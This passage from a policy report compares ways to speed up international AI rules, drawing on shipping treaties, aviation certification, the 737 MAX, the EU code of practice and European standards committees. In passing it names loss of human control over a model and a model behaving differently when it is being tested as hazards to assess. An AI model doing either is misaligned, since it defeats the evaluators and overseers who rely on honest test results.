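In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a draft "net-zero framework". It would limit the emissions from ships' fuel and require ships that exceeded the limits to buy "remedial units", with the money going into a fund. The framework would amend MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. MARPOL also uses tacit acceptance, and its amendments can enter into force no sooner than 16 months after adoption. The draft's schedule relied on this procedure. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) explains that the first monitoring year was to begin on 1 January 2028, soon after the 16 months would have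 ended.

At a special session that October, several delegations proposed explicit acceptance instead. Opponents who lost the vote could then have stopped the rules by not accepting them, whereas tacit acceptance required them to gather enough objections. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, thought that explicit acceptance might make the framework start much later or not at all, and that some duties might fall due before the rules were in force.

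The vote on procedure never took place. Singapore moved to adjourn, Saudi Arabia asked for a vote on the motion, and it passed by 57 to 49, according to Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework* reports that 127 delegations took part, which implies about 21 abstentions. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea had supported the framework in April but abstained, and China and India voted to adjourn.

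Governments disagreed partly over whether a pollution treaty could include a price. The IMO's legal staff had advised that it could if the parties decided it should. More than a year later, several delegations still maintained that compulsory payments fell outside that part of MARPOL, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 but did not reconvene the special session, so it did not vote on adoption. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that members instead agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued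 that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and certification.

The outline is also weaker than the framework. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces two levels of emission limits with a single level that would split in two at an unspecified date, and it leaves the limits undecided. Under the outline, companies could also invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Yet most countries had backed the framework's core design, and World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames "a handful of countries" for the deadlock.

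Blaming tacit acceptance for this would be unfair. The United States and Saudi Arabia strongly opposed the fuel charge, so it would have been hard to adopt under any procedure, and a treaty that needed ratification might have fared worse. But tacit acceptance did raise the stakes of the adoption vote, because a country that lost could not simply decline to ratify.

The dispute also held up three uncontroversial amendments to MARPOL that were bundled with the framework. BIMCO was relieved that the meeting did not choose explicit acceptance, because the IMO had used the tacit procedure for about 50 years and a single exception could have become a precedent. Dominguez also wanted to keep the tacit procedure, according to Argus Media.

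Comparing the shipping framework with the novichok case suggests that an annex can suit even a politically contentious subject. The chemical weapons dispute was more bitter, but the change added some chemicals to a list whose purpose nobody questioned. The shipping framework created a new kind of obligation that would cost some countries a great deal of money.

### What an AI annex could contain

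Reporting formats are the easiest part of an AI agreement to put in an annex. If the main agreement requires developers to report serious incidents, the annex can specify what goes in a report, such as the model's version, the tools it had access to and the harm it caused. Adding a field for the number of AI agents involved would help investigators and add little work for developers.

Test suites are also suitable for an annex, because they quickly stop being useful. The main text could require developers to test whether a model helps unskilled people break into computers, and the annex could name the accepted tests. The annex should probably leave out the questions, because developers could train models on them. A body of national evaluators could hold the questions and change them without an amendment. Larger changes, such as replacing single questions with week-long tasks, would be made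 by amending the annex.

Capability thresholds are harder. A threshold might say that extra security duties begin when a model completes more than 20 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test. Lowering it to 10 per cent could bring a dozen more companies under the rules, even though the change looks like a technical correction. The Montreal Protocol offers a way to limit this problem. The main text could name the hazards and the duties, and let the annex body move a threshold only for those hazards and within stated limits. Governments would then know when they signed how much the annex could change.

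Some contents would turn an AI annex into another net-zero framework:

- whether a government may forbid a release
- whether developers must pay into a fund or compensate victims
- whether the rules cover military models or models with downloadable weights
- whether a disputed hazard, such as political persuasion, counts as a hazard at all

These belong in the main agreement, however slowly governments negotiate it.

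An AI agreement would also need something like the general ban on chemical weapons. If its duties applied only to the capabilities listed in the annex, a developer that discovered an unlisted danger would have no duty to act until governments updated the list. A general clause in the main text could require developers to deal with any severe hazard they find, and the annex could list only the hazards that all developers must test for.

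An AI version of the tonnage test could weight objections by computing power, but the United States hosts most of the world's AI computing power, so it could block any change by itself. Without weighting, countries that have no frontier developers could impose testing requirements on the few that do, and those few would have little reason to join. A double majority like the Montreal Protocol's might be a workable compromise, with changes requiring a majority of the countries that host frontier developers and a majority of the rest.

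### The EU's power to move its compute threshold

The EU's AI Act already includes a lighter procedure. The European Commission can change the compute threshold for models with systemic risk by delegated act, which is a rule it makes under a power granted by legislators. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The change takes effect if neither objects, which makes this a form of tacit acceptance with two parties instead of 150.

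The EU's treaties also separate technical from political matters by allowing delegated acts only for "non-essential elements" of a law. The Commission can use these acts to change the number of operations, but not to exempt a whole industry or create a new penalty.

The Commission does not appear to have used the power, and the threshold remains at 10²⁵ operations. Changing the number would still leave out computing power used after training, but the Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which may have made an amendment seem less urgent. Like the unchanged list of chemicals, the threshold suggests that a quick procedure is of little use until somebody has a strong reason to start it.

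### An annex update from start to finish

Suppose governments have already agreed on a framework for frontier models, with an annex that names a test of hacking ability. Amendments to the annex need a two-thirds vote in a council of parties, and then take effect unless a third of all parties object. In January 2027, a national testing institute finds that nearly every new model gets full marks on the test, and proposes a harder one.

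| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The institute submits its proposal | 11 January 2027 | |
| An expert panel tries the new test on existing models and recommends it | 12 March 2027 | 60 |
| Governments and developers finish commenting | 26 April 2027 | 45 |
| The council adopts the amendment | 26 May 2027 | 30 |
| The objection period ends | 24 August 2027 | 90 |
| The new test applies to every release | 23 October 2027 | 60 |
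| Total | | 285 |

Adopting an annex update takes 135 days, compared with about two years at ICAO. The update applies after a little over nine months, compared with roughly two years and eight months for ICAO's Amendment 25. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about fivefold during the annex update, compared with 64-fold in two years. During those nine months, a leading developer would still release four or five models under the old test.

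Most of the time is saved before adoption. The objection period is as long as ICAO's, but the comment period is half as long. The council then votes a month after comments close, compared with almost a year for Amendment 25. These shorter deadlines are realistic only because the amendment they apply to replaces one test and changes nothing else.

The timetable could easily slip. It assumes the harder test already exists, but METR's latest tasks came out about six months after models had outgrown the old ones. A similar wait would bring the total to more than 15 months. If any single party could send the amendment to an annual conference, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one objection might add another eight months. An annex body should therefore start writing the next test as soon as it adopts the current one.

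An emergency route could be much quicker. The council might be allowed to impose a six-month restriction while the normal procedure runs, for example by requiring developers to withhold a certain capability from the public. ICAO's battery ban suggests that the emergency route could take about two months if the members already agree about the danger.

No international agreement on frontier models has an annex that can change without every state's consent, so governments would first have to negotiate a framework and bring it into force through explicit acceptance. The Montreal Protocol took 16 months to get from signature to entry into force. The 1974 SOLAS convention, which introduced tacit acceptance for ship safety, itself needed explicit acceptance and did not enter into force until May 1980.

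## Reliance on national regulators and specialist bodies

Governments could avoid waiting for a new treaty by agreeing internationally only on minimum terms and leaving the detailed tests to existing organisations. A national regulator, a government AI institute or an industry group can write a test without the agreement of 193 states, and can replace it when it no longer suits newer models. Aviation has long worked roughly this way. ICAO sets minimum standards, and each state certifies its own aircraft, pilots and airlines.

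### How aviation divides the work

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires each member state to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that other members issue, provided that the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. An aircraft registered in Brazil can therefore land in Japan without a Japanese inspector examining it first. Approving a new design is a separate step. The authority in the manufacturer's home country examines the design, and other authorities then validate the result, often under bilateral agreements that specify which findings they will accept without repeating the work.

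Recognition only makes sense if states meet the minimum, so ICAO has audited its members under a mandatory programme since 1999. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how ICAO's auditors examine a state's aviation laws and whether it carries them out, for example when it licenses pilots or deals with safety problems. ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance and can declare a "significant safety concern" if a state seems unable to oversee its airlines or airports properly.

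ICAO cannot ground aircraft, so other governments enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators itself, and it can bar or restrict the airlines of a country that falls below ICAO's standards. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until it restored the country's rating in September 2023. China and the EU have related rules. Trager and colleagues cite a study that found that treaties tied to trade are much more likely than others to achieve their aims.

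States that fail an audit can also get help. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first version of Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and the EU's aviation agency followed within weeks. The aircraft had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots lost control. The two crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people.

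US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. According to the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing (32 per cent). By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 per cent).

Delegation on this scale was normal, and the FAA could not have done all the work itself. Its more serious failure was knowing too little about the work it had delegated. Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and key FAA certification engineers told the inspector general they had not known about the change. A review by American experts and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

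Foreign authorities had relied largely on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing, so an incomplete description of one piece of software supported approvals around the world. ICAO's audits were unlikely to catch the problem because they examine a state's oversight system, not individual aircraft. The United States had one of the most experienced regulators in the world and would have passed almost any test of institutional capacity.

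National regulators can move fast. Nine days after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA issued an emergency order on how pilots should handle a faulty sensor reading. No ICAO amendment could have come so soon. But the order did not prevent the second crash. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software.

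After the second crash, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Recognising the US certification had spread the original mistake to other states, but it did not prevent them from grounding the aircraft before the United States did.

They were also slower to restore it. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The EU's agency insisted on its own review of the design, carried out much of it in parallel, and finished ten weeks after the FAA. That seems a short delay for a second opinion, given that the aircraft was grounded in Europe for 98 weeks in total. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

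In December 2020 the US Congress tightened the rules on delegation. Manufacturers must now disclose more safety-critical information, and the FAA must individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The EU's agency said it would examine American designs more closely, so mutual recognition continued but became less automatic.

Mutual recognition of test results would save AI developers a lot of time. If ten national institutes each tested a model for two weeks, one after another, the tests would take 20 weeks, during which a leading developer would probably release two more models. If nine of them accepted the first one's results, testing would take two weeks. The MAX suggests a compromise in which authorities accept most of one another's results but run their own tests for the most dangerous capabilities, at the same time as the first authority. The other authorities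 would also need to know exactly which version of the model the first had tested, with which tools, and what the developer had changed since.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose extending the aviation model to civilian AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own regulators, rather than companies or models. To earn a certificate, a jurisdiction would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them.

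In one version, each country would license the development and release of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ operations as an example of the compute threshold, which would need adjusting over time. National regulators would deal with the companies directly. Trager and colleagues expect this to allow quick responses to violations and to keep developers' technical secrets away from international staff who might leak them.

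Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. A stronger version would make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that failed to enforce them would risk losing its own certificate. Countries would then punish violators by default, whereas punishment normally depends on someone finding the political will. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger version would be harder to launch and that one key country's departure could cause it to collapse.

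Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to one modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The agency would monitor particular companies and data centres and might eventually inspect them. Belfield regards the difference between the two models as one of degree. Unlike ICAO, however, the IAEA is backed by a non-proliferation treaty. Belfield would give an AI agency similar backing through an agreement that barred countries without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips.

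Trager and colleagues object that referring violations to the UN Security Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, is slow and highly politicised. The Boeing 737 MAX case supports Belfield on a different point, because it shows that a body that certifies only countries can miss a dangerous product in a country with a good regulator.

Enforcement would be difficult under either plan. A government can refuse to let an aircraft land, but a customs officer has no comparable way of telling whether a company in an uncertified country used its own AI to write the software in a washing machine. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Chips are physical, but they can still be diverted. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that US lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive in December about chips that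 had allegedly gone to China through another company. Belfield concedes that controls on chips would matter less if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for large data centres.

The threat of exclusion also works best when the excluded country would lose more than the countries excluding it. In aviation, the United States does much of the excluding, but in AI it is home to most of the leading developers. If it declined to seek a certificate, other countries would have to give up American AI or ignore their own rule. The EU seems unlikely to give up American AI, since it has already postponed its high-risk rules partly because compliance was proving too burdensome.

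Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of the new system within six months of a global summit. More than three years after the proposal, no such organisation exists. They also suggested that a smaller group of countries could start and admit others later. This would be faster, but the system would have less legitimacy among countries outside the group.

Two international arrangements, known as IAF and ILAC, already provide a small part of the infrastructure for mutual recognition by letting countries rely on one another's accredited certifiers and laboratories. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that ranks countries, counts membership of either as one sign of readiness for mutual recognition in AI. These arrangements establish that a laboratory is competent to run a test, but a test for frontier models still has to be written.

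### What the faster bodies have produced

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is the most substantial text so far. The Commission's AI Office held the first meeting on 30 September 2024 and published the code on 10 July 2025, just over nine months later and ten weeks after its deadline. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, but 13 independent experts wrote the code and did not need a vote or consensus among the participants.

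The fairest comparison for the code is EN 18286, the European quality management standard, because both support the AI Act. The code appeared about a year after the Act was published, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard exactly two years after publication.

The code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the most capable models. Its signatories agree to assess four kinds of severe risk:

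- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Developers that sign the code also promise to send the AI Office a report before releasing a model, and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and explains its reasoning to the AI Office. The code was written quickly partly because it left that decision to developers, and a standards committee might have found it the hardest question to settle.

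Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A developer can cite the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, although doing so gives no presumption of conformity. One that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance another way. The code therefore has more practical force than an ordinary industry guideline. The Commission expects to review it at least every two years.

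Government AI institutes work on narrower questions. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. AISI (2026), the UK's institute, lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

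The members have run joint tests, including one of AI agents, published in July 2025. At their meeting in San Diego that December, they discussed how to run automated evaluations. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, described the resulting "preliminary consensus" in February. The American institute, which is part of NIST, had already released its own draft practices for automated benchmark tests for public comment. The agreement among ten institutes on how to run a test appeared about two months after the meeting, but it is not binding and sets no score that a model must reach.

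NIST has also tried to speed up the formal bodies' work. In March 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", preliminary texts that NIST writes with public comments and then offers to a standards body as a starting point. It published an outline on testing AI that July and a longer one on documenting models and datasets by September. The standards body's members are free to discard a zero draft and start again, so it saves time only if they accept most of it.

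The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published several technical reports in 2025, covering capability assessments in April, risk thresholds and safeguards in June, and third-party assessments in August. The reports describe what leading companies do or consider good practice, and each member decides whether to follow them. The Forum does not publish when work on each report began, so the drafting times are unknown.

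| Text | Drafting time | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 9 months | Voluntary, but helps signatories show compliance with the AI Act |
| AI institutes' preliminary consensus on automated evaluations | About 2 months after the meeting | None |
| NIST zero draft on testing | 4 months from the start of the pilot to an outline | None unless a standards body adopts it |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Unknown | None beyond members' own decisions |
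| EN 18286 | 38 months from the Commission's request to adoption | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity |
| ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management | About 4 to 5 years | Voluntary |

The texts in the table differ too much in length and ambition to compare their speed fairly. Still, the informal bodies save time mostly by not seeking agreement among many countries, and their texts have little force unless a government backs them. The EU code has that backing because the AI Act provides for it.

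### Handing over settled subjects

Roberts and Ziosi conclude from their interviews that the formal standards bodies should take on well-established, "trailing-edge" issues rather than try to "standardise the frontier". They want these bodies to develop partners that can handle "leading-edge" technical issues. For example, ISO might standardise how a developer documents its training data, while an AI institute works out how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

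This would make good use of consensus, which is more likely to produce a sound text when members can compare methods that already work. It would also leave the newest hazards to the bodies with the least formal authority, so a developer could ignore their advice before anyone else had a rule. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring developers to follow the partners' current tests until a formal standard replaced them.

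Somebody would also have to decide when a subject is settled. A method for testing models' hacking ability might look settled because three institutes had used it for a year, but a new kind of model could make it useless just as ISO's members began voting on it. It might be sensible to hand over to ISO only the parts that have stayed useful through several generations of models, such as how to report results, and leave the test questions with the institutes.

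*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers three groups through which the institutes could feed their work into standards. It rates each on responsiveness (how quickly it can adapt), legitimacy and technical expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly allies of the United States | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
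| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Wide membership, as in the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the trade-off they describe is plausible. The last example is odd, because interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, requires much expertise and is far from settled. The paper notes that NIST thinks the subject needs more scientific groundwork. Roberts and Ziosi's division would give it to the specialists.

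The existing network resembles the first group, but it has moved away from the task the paper described as best suited to that group. According to AISI, the network now concentrates on the science of evaluation. The institutes may find it easier to agree on how to measure a hazard than on how much of it to allow.

Aviation has more experience with handing work to other bodies. In 2022 associations of aerospace manufacturers (ICCAIA), airports (ACI), air traffic controllers (IFATCA) and air navigation providers (CANSO) complained in *Policymaking and Processes for Innovation* that the speed and volume of innovation could overwhelm regulators and possibly ICAO itself. They asked ICAO to make more regular use of "direct submission", in which industry or another standards body drafts a text and sends it to the Air Navigation Commission. ICAO would still review and edit the draft, and states would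 still make the decision. The associations also wanted states to recognise one another's certificates and audits more often, to avoid duplicate work.

Direct submission could shorten the panel stage, which took eight years for the operators' rules on remotely piloted aircraft. But an outside drafter would still have to satisfy every other expert group affected by a broad text. Direct submission is better suited to narrow subjects, such as the associations' own example of aircraft flying in formation to save fuel, which industry had already tested.

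Three years later, the technical bodies were still asking for closer links. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, and three similar organisations sought a renewed partnership at ICAO's Assembly (EUROCAE, 2025). They said they were working to "reactivate and reinforce" a roundtable through which ICAO and outside bodies could divide the work and avoid duplication. This suggests that maintaining a division of labour takes continued effort, even in an industry where everyone accepts the principle.

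### Divergent rules

Because each national regulator can act alone, a developer may face a different test in each market, and a test result from one country may mean little in the next. The United States has this problem within its own borders. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that the Trump administration has tried to remove rules it considers burdensome, but states have continued to pass AI laws. One of these states, Illinois, has the strongest requirements for frontier developers in the country so far, according to Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026).

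National action also depends on legislatures. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three main US bills on frontier AI had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The bills differ on who would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. A foreign regulator deciding whether to recognise American results would want to know which system produced them. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a foreign government would have no federal minimum to compare with its own.

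The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 23-fold during that delay, not counting the time the bill takes to pass. A national regulator acts quickly once it exists and has the necessary powers, but setting one up can take as long as writing an international standard.

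Countries may also compete by offering lighter rules. Trager and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom" in which each government fears losing AI companies to the others. Shipping has a partial remedy, because a port can inspect or detain a ship whatever flag it flies. The AI equivalent is a law that covers models sold in a market wherever their developers are based, as the EU's AI Act does. This works for large markets, but a developer might leave a small one.

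The same pressure could arise among private regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers join private governance bodies that would set and enforce standards, partly with the help of AI. In return, members would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models, though a body could withdraw this protection from a member that broke its rules. Bodies could specialise, for example in companies that sell AI agents.

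Private specialist bodies could probably revise a test within weeks. But if several competed for the same developers, a strict one might lose members to a lenient one, much as New Zealand's private building certifiers competed with councils for builders' business. A government would have to supervise the bodies closely enough to prevent this, which would require some of the technical staff that the plan was meant to make unnecessary.

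### Dependence on developers

Developers have the models, the usage data and many of the best-informed experts, so any specialist body needs their help. But companies may define the hazards to suit their existing practices, or show testers only what they choose to, as happened at the FAA.

Anthropic's draft federal bill became public in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The episode shows why governments might hesitate to let even a safety-minded developer draft the rules, though it does not show bad faith, since Anthropic has supported outside scrutiny in other ways.

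A coalition of advocacy groups made the same argument in a letter to the US Senate that September. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups ask for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", and for mandatory, independent audits. They say the companies' voluntary commitments have led to some progress but go only as far as each company allows.

Independence means little unless it is specified in some detail. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, covers outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. The evaluators should also keep full editorial control and disclose how much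 access they had. Such disclosure would have been useful in the MAX case, because foreign authorities could have seen how little the FAA had examined itself.

According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. None of the bills could have required this so soon. But an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to report problems for fear of losing the contract.

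Insurers have different incentives, since they pay when something goes wrong. Trout and colleagues note that American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and they want similar organisations to write standards for AI agents and accredit auditors. Governments could then recognise the effective standards in guidance or purchasing rules. This might work well for ordinary accidents, where a careless customer costs the insurer money, but it is less promising for the worst hazards. Trout and colleagues themselves expect societal-scale disasters to need special institutions and government support, because the losses would exceed what ordinary insurance can cover.

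### Countries without their own testers

Most countries have no institute that can test a frontier model. Kenya is the only member of the institutes' network that is not a rich economy. Countries without an institute can recognise test results from elsewhere, so a country with two AI experts can rely on the work of one with 200. Trager and colleagues would also let a country ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, while the country's own authorities impose any penalties. That would spare the country the cost of building an agency and keeping its methods up to date.

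A country that depends on foreign testers has little influence over what they look for, and this can make the tests worse as well as less fair. In 2025 the institutes published results from joint tests of models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A regulator in Nairobi who relied on a certificate based only on English tests would have learned very little about how a model responds to harmful requests in Kiswahili.

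## Whether faster procedures cost legitimacy

Each of the three remedies gives decisions to a smaller group: the assessors of a safety case, the council in charge of an annex, or a regulator in another country. Critics object that this makes decisions faster but less legitimate. Their objection depends on whether slow procedures give the people affected a real say, which is partly a factual question. Some of the best evidence comes from the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act.

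### How much time each WTO principle takes

The WTO committee adopted its six principles for international standards in 2000, and some take much more time to follow than others. Transparency takes a fairly predictable amount of time. A standards body has to announce its work, publish drafts and let people comment, and each round of comments usually takes two or three months. Reaching consensus has no fixed timetable, because nobody knows in advance how long members will hold out.

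Openness means letting bodies from every WTO member take part. This adds no step to the procedure, though more participants will send more comments. Attention to developing countries can mean longer deadlines, but funding for staff and travel can partly replace the extra time. Coherence requires a body not to duplicate or contradict other bodies' work, and checking this can be slow. For example, ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft spent four years consulting other expert groups about one set of rules.

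Under the principle of effectiveness and relevance, standards bodies should respond to scientific and technological developments and review obsolete standards. A committee that spends five years on a text on AI may therefore fall short of this principle while carefully following the other five.

The WTO's appeal judges have also been stricter about openness than about consensus. In a 2002 dispute between Peru and the EU over which fish could be sold as sardines, they held that an international standard does not have to be adopted by consensus. Ten years later, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna, they rejected a definition from a body that admitted new members only by invitation. The later ruling used the six principles, which include consensus, to interpret the treaty, so a body that gave up consensus would still take a legal risk.

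On this reasoning, a standard adopted by a two-thirds vote in a body open to every country may have a better claim to be international than one adopted unanimously in a closed body. If the ten-member network of AI institutes admits newcomers only by invitation, a test that all ten members agreed on might still not count as an international standard.

### State consent

Traditionally, international law binds a state only to rules it has accepted. For a small country, the power to refuse may be the only protection against rules that larger countries write to suit themselves. Voluntary standards respect this principle, at least formally. It is harder to defend binding a state to an annex amendment it voted against, although the state agreed to the amendment procedure when it joined.

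In "Against Consent" (2012), the American law professor Andrew Guzman argued that requiring consent gives every state a veto and so blocks rules that would make the world much better off. Suppose a rule on AI testing would bring a gain of 1 to each of 190 countries and a loss of 20 to each of three countries with large AI industries. The net gain is 190 − 60 = 130, but any of the three can veto the rule. The others could offer compensation, but each of the three could hold out for more than its loss.

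Majority voting, by contrast, can adopt a rule whose total losses exceed its gains. If the benefit were only 0.1 per country, the rule would produce total gains of 19 and total losses of 60, but it would still pass by 190 votes to three. Neither procedure reliably picks the better rule, because votes do not measure how much each country gains or loses.

Supporters of weaker consent point to global public goods, such as a stable climate, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. Each state therefore has a reason to let others provide them. Nico Krisch examined this argument in "The Decay of Consent" (2014) and found that governments had seldom replaced consent with majority voting. More often, decisions had moved to informal bodies or to a few powerful states acting alone, so a country that gives up its veto may not get a vote in return.

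The argument fits some AI hazards much better than others. If a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, the outbreak can cross borders, so every country's safety depends on the least careful developer. That is a fairly strong case for binding a reluctant state. The case is weaker for limits on political persuasion by chatbots, because countries can set different limits and mostly live with the results themselves. An annex subject to majority voting could reasonably cover pathogens and leave out persuasion.

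### Who sits on the European AI committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own list for *Bias baked in*. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles or whom others described as members, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources, for a total of 143.

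| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. The count included four current employees of Microsoft, four of IBM and four of Huawei.

The list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the researchers missed 57, and the share from companies and consultancies could be as low as 39 per cent, if none of the 57 belonged to either, or as high as 68 per cent, if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online, but consultants looking for clients probably have more reason to advertise it than civil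 servants do.

The committee's secretariat did not answer the request for a list. CEN and CENELEC later described their practices in an annex to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, where they did not dispute the count. They pointed out that anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national body, and that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, including through a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

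The Commission gave a different figure in the same reply. A questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months before the launch, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was in the majority.

The figures may conflict less than they seem to. If the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list were counted as independents, companies would make up 38 per cent and everyone else 62 per cent. Outsiders cannot check how the inclusiveness group classified consultants, because its results are on a platform that only participants can use. Both totals depend heavily on what consultants are assumed to represent, and consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them.

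The committee's composition also matters less than it might, because its experts only draft the standards and national standards bodies vote on them. The European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests have no vote. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry supplies more than half the members of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Only two of the 89 British members come from civil society.

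As at ISO, a company can be represented on several national committees at once. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. This is a single anonymous account, but it shows how the usual test for consensus can fail, because a chair who counts countries may count the same company several times.

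Even so, large companies have not always got their way. According to an expert who took part, these companies pressed the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard, and the dispute delayed work on the standard by more than a year. The Commission concluded that the ISO standard was unsuitable, and the committee wrote its own. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for it. The Commission's power to refuse the text seems to have mattered at least as much here as the search for consensus.

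### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to require consultants to disclose their clients.

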